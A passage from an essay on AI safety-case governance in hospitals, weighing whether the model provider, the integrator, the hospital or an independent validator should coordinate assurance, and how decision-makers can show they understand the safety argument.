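The provider is the weakest candidate. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it was to analyse an electric motor for cars without knowing which car would use it. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, such as a motor at each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

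An independent body is better suited to checking claims than to owning them. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator", a tool that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence genuine. They also propose a registry of approved versions. A registry could also show, for example, that 60 hospitals depend on the same model, so one bad update could affect them all. No single hospital could support a claim about that risk.

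Existing regulators would need help with such work. McDermid and colleagues point out that a regulator for one industry usually lacks the legal power and capacity to deal with risks beyond it. They suggest that national AI regulators advise the others and take charge of failures that cross industries. A health regulator could then judge the letters while the AI regulator examined the model behind them.

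For this hospital, the integrator should probably coordinate. It is the only party that works directly with both of the others, and it can redesign the tool when a claim fails. The hospital should own the top-level claim and have the right to stop the tool at any time. An outside checker should examine the interface claims, because the integrator has a commercial reason to accept weak evidence for them.

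The integrator needs to start before anyone has settled the design, and to stay in the role while the tool is in use. British construction projects have separate coordinators for design and building, and often neither takes charge of temporary works. The hospital should also keep its own copy of the safety case, because the integrator could close down or lose the contract.

A large hospital that uses many AI tools may have to coordinate them itself. If one company's tool writes notes from conversations with patients and another's turns those notes into letters, neither company can easily see how an error passes from one to the other. A small practice could not do this, so if it appoints nobody to coordinate its tools, the job should fall to the integrator, much as British law passes most of a householder's duties to the builder.

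Whoever coordinates, the person who approves the tool for the hospital has to understand the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose a written statement in which decision-makers claim to understand the decision well enough and support that claim with evidence. They must show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it, and predict what would follow from a change. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

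The hospital's medical director might have to predict what happens if the filter's catch rate falls to 83 per cent. The answer is 17 harmful letters a year, provided that clinicians still catch 80 per cent of what gets through. A director who adds that condition has probably understood where the argument is weak. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would distinguish understanding from good preparation.
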